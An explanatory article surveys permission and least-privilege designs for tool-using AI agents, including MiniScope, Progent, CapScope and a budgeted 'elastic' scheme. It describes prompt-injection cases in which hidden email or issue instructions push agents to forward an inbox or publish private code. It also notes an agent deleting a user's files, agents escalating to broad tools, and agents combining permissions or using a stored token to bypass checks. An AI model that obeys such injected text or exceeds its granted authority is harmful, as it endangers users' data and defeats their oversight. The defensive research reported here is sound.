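If Maya asks an agent to "sort out the project folder", even a careful person couldn't tell whether she wants it to delete anything. A narrow interpretation may stop the agent halfway, and a broad one may let it delete her work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that dividing a request into permissions can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated request may include more than the user intended. It recommends judging authorization systems by the attacks they stop, their false refusals and the work they create for users.

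Noyan's classifier treats the task text as trusted, so it would grant excessive permissions if an attacker had altered that text. This could happen if Maya pasted a stranger's email into her request. Setting a limit on permissions early can provide some protection. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, which adds permission checks to a coding agent. CapScope predicts what the task needs and sets an upper limit before it reads any repository text or tool output, so an instruction hidden in the code can't influence that limit. If the agent hands part of the job to another agent, the second agent can't receive any authority beyond the limit.

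A limit set before the agent reads the code may block something the agent later finds it legitimately needs, such as a new library for Maya's failing test.

### MiniScope: the smallest set that covers a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) bases permissions on the agent's plan instead of the wording of the request. Services such as Gmail already group their functions into scopes, each of which gives an outside program a set of permissions. MiniScope treats a scope that allows more functions as more sensitive, and looks for the least sensitive combination of scopes that covers the plan.

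Suppose Alice asks an agent to check her email and add any events to her calendar. With simplified scopes and made-up costs, the choice might look like this.

| Scope | Functions it allows | Cost | Chosen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | List and read messages | 2 | Yes |
| Full mail | List, read, send and delete messages | 4 | No |
| Edit events | List, add and change events | 3 | Yes |
| Full calendar | The same, plus sharing and deleting calendars | 5 | No |

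In mathematical terms, this is an integer programming problem, which means that each scope is either in or out. Let *xₛ* be 1 if the agent gets scope *s* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *cₛ* be the scope's cost. In simplified form, the program minimises

Σ *cₛxₛ*

while making sure that at least one chosen scope allows each function in the plan. Here the lowest total is 2 + 3 = 5. The agent can then read Alice's mail but can't delete it, even if it misunderstands her.

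MiniScope asks the user to approve new permissions, keeps the user's credentials away from the agent, and blocks any call that the approved scopes don't cover. Zhu and colleagues tested it with the permission structures of ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, but language models wrote the test requests. When models chose the permissions instead of MiniScope, commercial models found the smallest set 70% to 83% of the time, and open models 20% to 34%. MiniScope slowed the agent by only a few per cent.

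A program that solves this problem exactly can still grant the wrong permissions, because the plan comes from the agent. If a hostile email causes the agent to plan a deletion, MiniScope will calculate the smallest set of scopes that allows deletion. Alice then has to notice and refuse. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user, so approval fatigue could return. MiniScope also can't stop extra calls within an approved scope, so an agent allowed to read one message may be able to read the whole mailbox.

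There may not even be a single smallest set of permissions for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's designers don't discuss this possibility. For example, an agent might be able to do a job with permission to read every calendar or with permission to read and edit just one. Neither permission includes the other, so the choice depends on whether Alice worries more about her privacy or about unwanted changes.

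### Progent: rules that can tighten without approval

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses written rules to control which tools an agent may call and with what inputs. A rule might let the agent send Slack messages to only one person. A language model can write the rules from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more, but a separate program enforces the rules.

In an example from the paper, Alice asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The agent has to read the email before it can determine what the list requires.

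| What the agent learns | Proposed change to the rules | Does it need approval? |
|---|---|---|
| The list asks for a summary of recent mail on Slack | Allow reading mail, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages | Yes |
| Alice's Slack name | Allow Slack messages only to Alice | No |
| A hidden instruction in another email says to forward the inbox to a stranger | Possibly allow sending email | Yes |

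Progent compares each new set of rules with the old one. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that rules *P* allow, it accepts new rules *P′* automatically only when

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that the new rules allow nothing the old ones didn't. Any other change needs approval. A model that falls for the hidden instruction can therefore request permission to send email but can't grant it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with planted attacks. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent remained about as useful. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. Both tests used GPT-4o, which is an old model by 2026.

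In these tests, the researchers approved every request for more permissions, to imitate a careless user. The approval step therefore stopped nothing, and the low attack rates came from the rules the model wrote. Even the rules written before the agent began reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. The tests don't show how well real users would judge the requests, but only 6% of rule changes needed approval, so people would see fewer prompts than they do when approving every action.

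Alice's to-do list and the attacker's instruction both arrive by email, and both require new permissions. Somebody has to tell them apart, and the testers in Anthropic's study did this badly. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which are hard to write by hand, and that hostile text could cause an update to loosen them. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that use only permitted calls, such as a seller tricking a shopping agent into preferring one of two products it was allowed to buy.

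### Elastic least privilege: authority with a price and a time limit

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose letting an agent's permissions grow and shrink while it works. The agent starts with a small baseline and can temporarily gain more permissions, up to a limit its owner sets. Each added permission expires and draws on a budget that refills over time. The agent sees how much of the budget each permission would use before it chooses what to do, and it can return a permission early to use less.

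The price per minute is

*s* × Σ *hw*,

added up over everything the agent has borrowed. The weight *w* might be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration, and *h* rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier *s* rises as the session gets closer to a dangerous combination of three things: text from strangers, private data, and a way to send data out or change something. With one of these, *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses any request that would add the third, whatever the budget.

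In one example, an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. It has already read public issues, so read access uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access would also let it change something, so the two together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, before any increase for repeated requests. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, borrows write access for six more and then returns both. This uses 93 units, compared with 240 if it had borrowed both for 20 minutes at the start.

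In another example, an issue contains an instruction to copy the user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to eight private repositories, until its remaining allowance is too small for a ninth. It never publishes anything, because the session contains both strangers' text and private data. That combination blocks publishing until the session ends, even after the read permissions expire. The owner also receives a single request for access to 22 more repositories, which would be hard to overlook when the task is to summarize issues.

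These figures come from a small simulation with parameters that Parkinson and colleagues chose to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how a real agent would behave. The design also blocks some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public repository, unless the owner makes an exception. And it fails if the agent can get authority without going through the program that issues permissions. On Maya's computer, for example, the agent could use a token stored in a file.

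### Do agents respond to the prices?

A later experiment tested whether agents choose different tools when they can see how much authority each one carries. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the 544 scenarios with eight models and added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The agents could ignore the labels. In this version, the first call to every ordinary tool failed and a second call succeeded.

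The labels reduced early use of broad tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while labels in the same format that showed response times did not reduce it for any model. But agents often postponed using a broad tool rather than avoiding it. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a broad one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools once and then used the same broad one. With labels and an instruction to prefer minimal permissions and retry at the same level, it called the first tool again and succeeded.

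The next table gives the share of scenarios that agents completed without using a broad tool at all.

| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Claude usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This was safe but left the task unfinished, so its low scores don't mean that it used broad tools often.

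The experiment also shows how much these measurements depend on the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B made over-privileged choices in 55.9% of scenarios in the original study but only 12.9% in the repeat, where it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist. The researchers recommend labels as a low-effort addition to enforced limits. Most of the elastic design, including the budget and the expiring permissions, remains untested.

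### Permissions that combine across agents

The elastic design watches for dangerous combinations in one session, including any agents that the first one starts. Separately assigned agents can also combine their permissions. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a way to look for this in a company before anything goes wrong. It rests on four definitions:

- The blast radius of two actions measures how far apart they are in the organisation. It equals *F* × 2^−(2*D*+1), where *D* is the depth of the smallest unit containing both resources, and *F* runs from 1 to 2 according to their sensitivity.
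- The influence graph has an arrow from one agent to another if the second can read something the first can write, or if they can exchange messages. The largest blast radius between their relevant actions must also reach a threshold that the company sets.
- An agent's effective autonomy consists of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows.
- Collusion means that connected agents could approve each other's access, manipulate an approval, or join parts of the company that its policy keeps separate. The agents don't need to intend it.

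In one worked example, a finance agent can write wire transfers and add entries to a queue of signing approvals. An engineering agent can read that queue and a release manifest, which lists what goes into a software release. An approval in the queue can unlock the manifest. The chain is therefore

finance agent → approval queue → engineering agent → release manifest.

Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, one level below the top of the company, so *D* is 1. With *F* at 1.75, the blast radius between the wire transfers and the manifest is 1.75 × 2^−3, or about 0.219. This just reaches the company's threshold, so the graph gets an arrow, and the approval makes the pair a case of collusion. But each agent stays well below the single-agent limit of 0.5, and someone reviewing either one alone would find nothing wrong.

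Parisel presents this as a reason to review the arrangement, not as evidence that data would flow along the chain. The model leaves out time and the order of events. It also gives reading and deleting the same file a blast radius of zero, so other checks have to distinguish the two.

The idea applies to a home computer, though the calculation mostly doesn't. Alice's mail agent passes invoices to her payment agent, so the two are connected even though neither has the other's permissions. If Maya runs several agents under her own account, almost any of them can write files that the others read, so nearly every pair could influence each other. Her home folder also isn't divided into departments, which would help identify the connections that matter. Running the agents under separate accounts would remove many of these connections.

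### From test services to a home computer

Most of this evidence comes from companies or simulations.

| Work | What the researchers used | What a home computer would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Simulated tools that could all do the job | Tests with real files and tools that only partly overlap |
| Noyan | Invented company tasks | Examples of household requests and the permissions they need |
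| Zhu and colleagues | Real services' permissions and generated requests | Similar permissions for local files and programs |
| Shi and colleagues | Simulated services | Rules that can limit what a shell command does |
| Parisel | A worked example of a company | Boundaries between agents under the same account |

MiniScope's approach applies best to online accounts, because Maya's Gmail has the same scopes as anyone else's. Given a plan that involved only reading and suggesting, MiniScope would have granted Summer Yue's agent read-only access, which could have prevented the deletions.

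Permissions are harder to fit to local work. A tool that sends Slack messages does one thing, and a rule can check the recipient. A coding agent's shell can do almost anything, and the text of a command such as `npm test` doesn't show what the project's scripts will do. CapScope comes closest to Maya's situation because it controls an agent that reads, writes and edits files and runs commands. But like Claude Code's reviewer, it checks commands before they run, so a sandbox is still needed to limit what they do once running.

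After an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026, experts from companies, governments and universities recommended tying an agent's permissions to its current task instead of to a lasting identity, and adjusting them as the task changes. They divided the work among the agent's developer, the organisation that deploys it and the cloud company that isolates it. When Maya installs an agent on her own computer, she takes on the deploying organisation's role, which includes setting the agent's limits and deciding when it must ask for more permissions.
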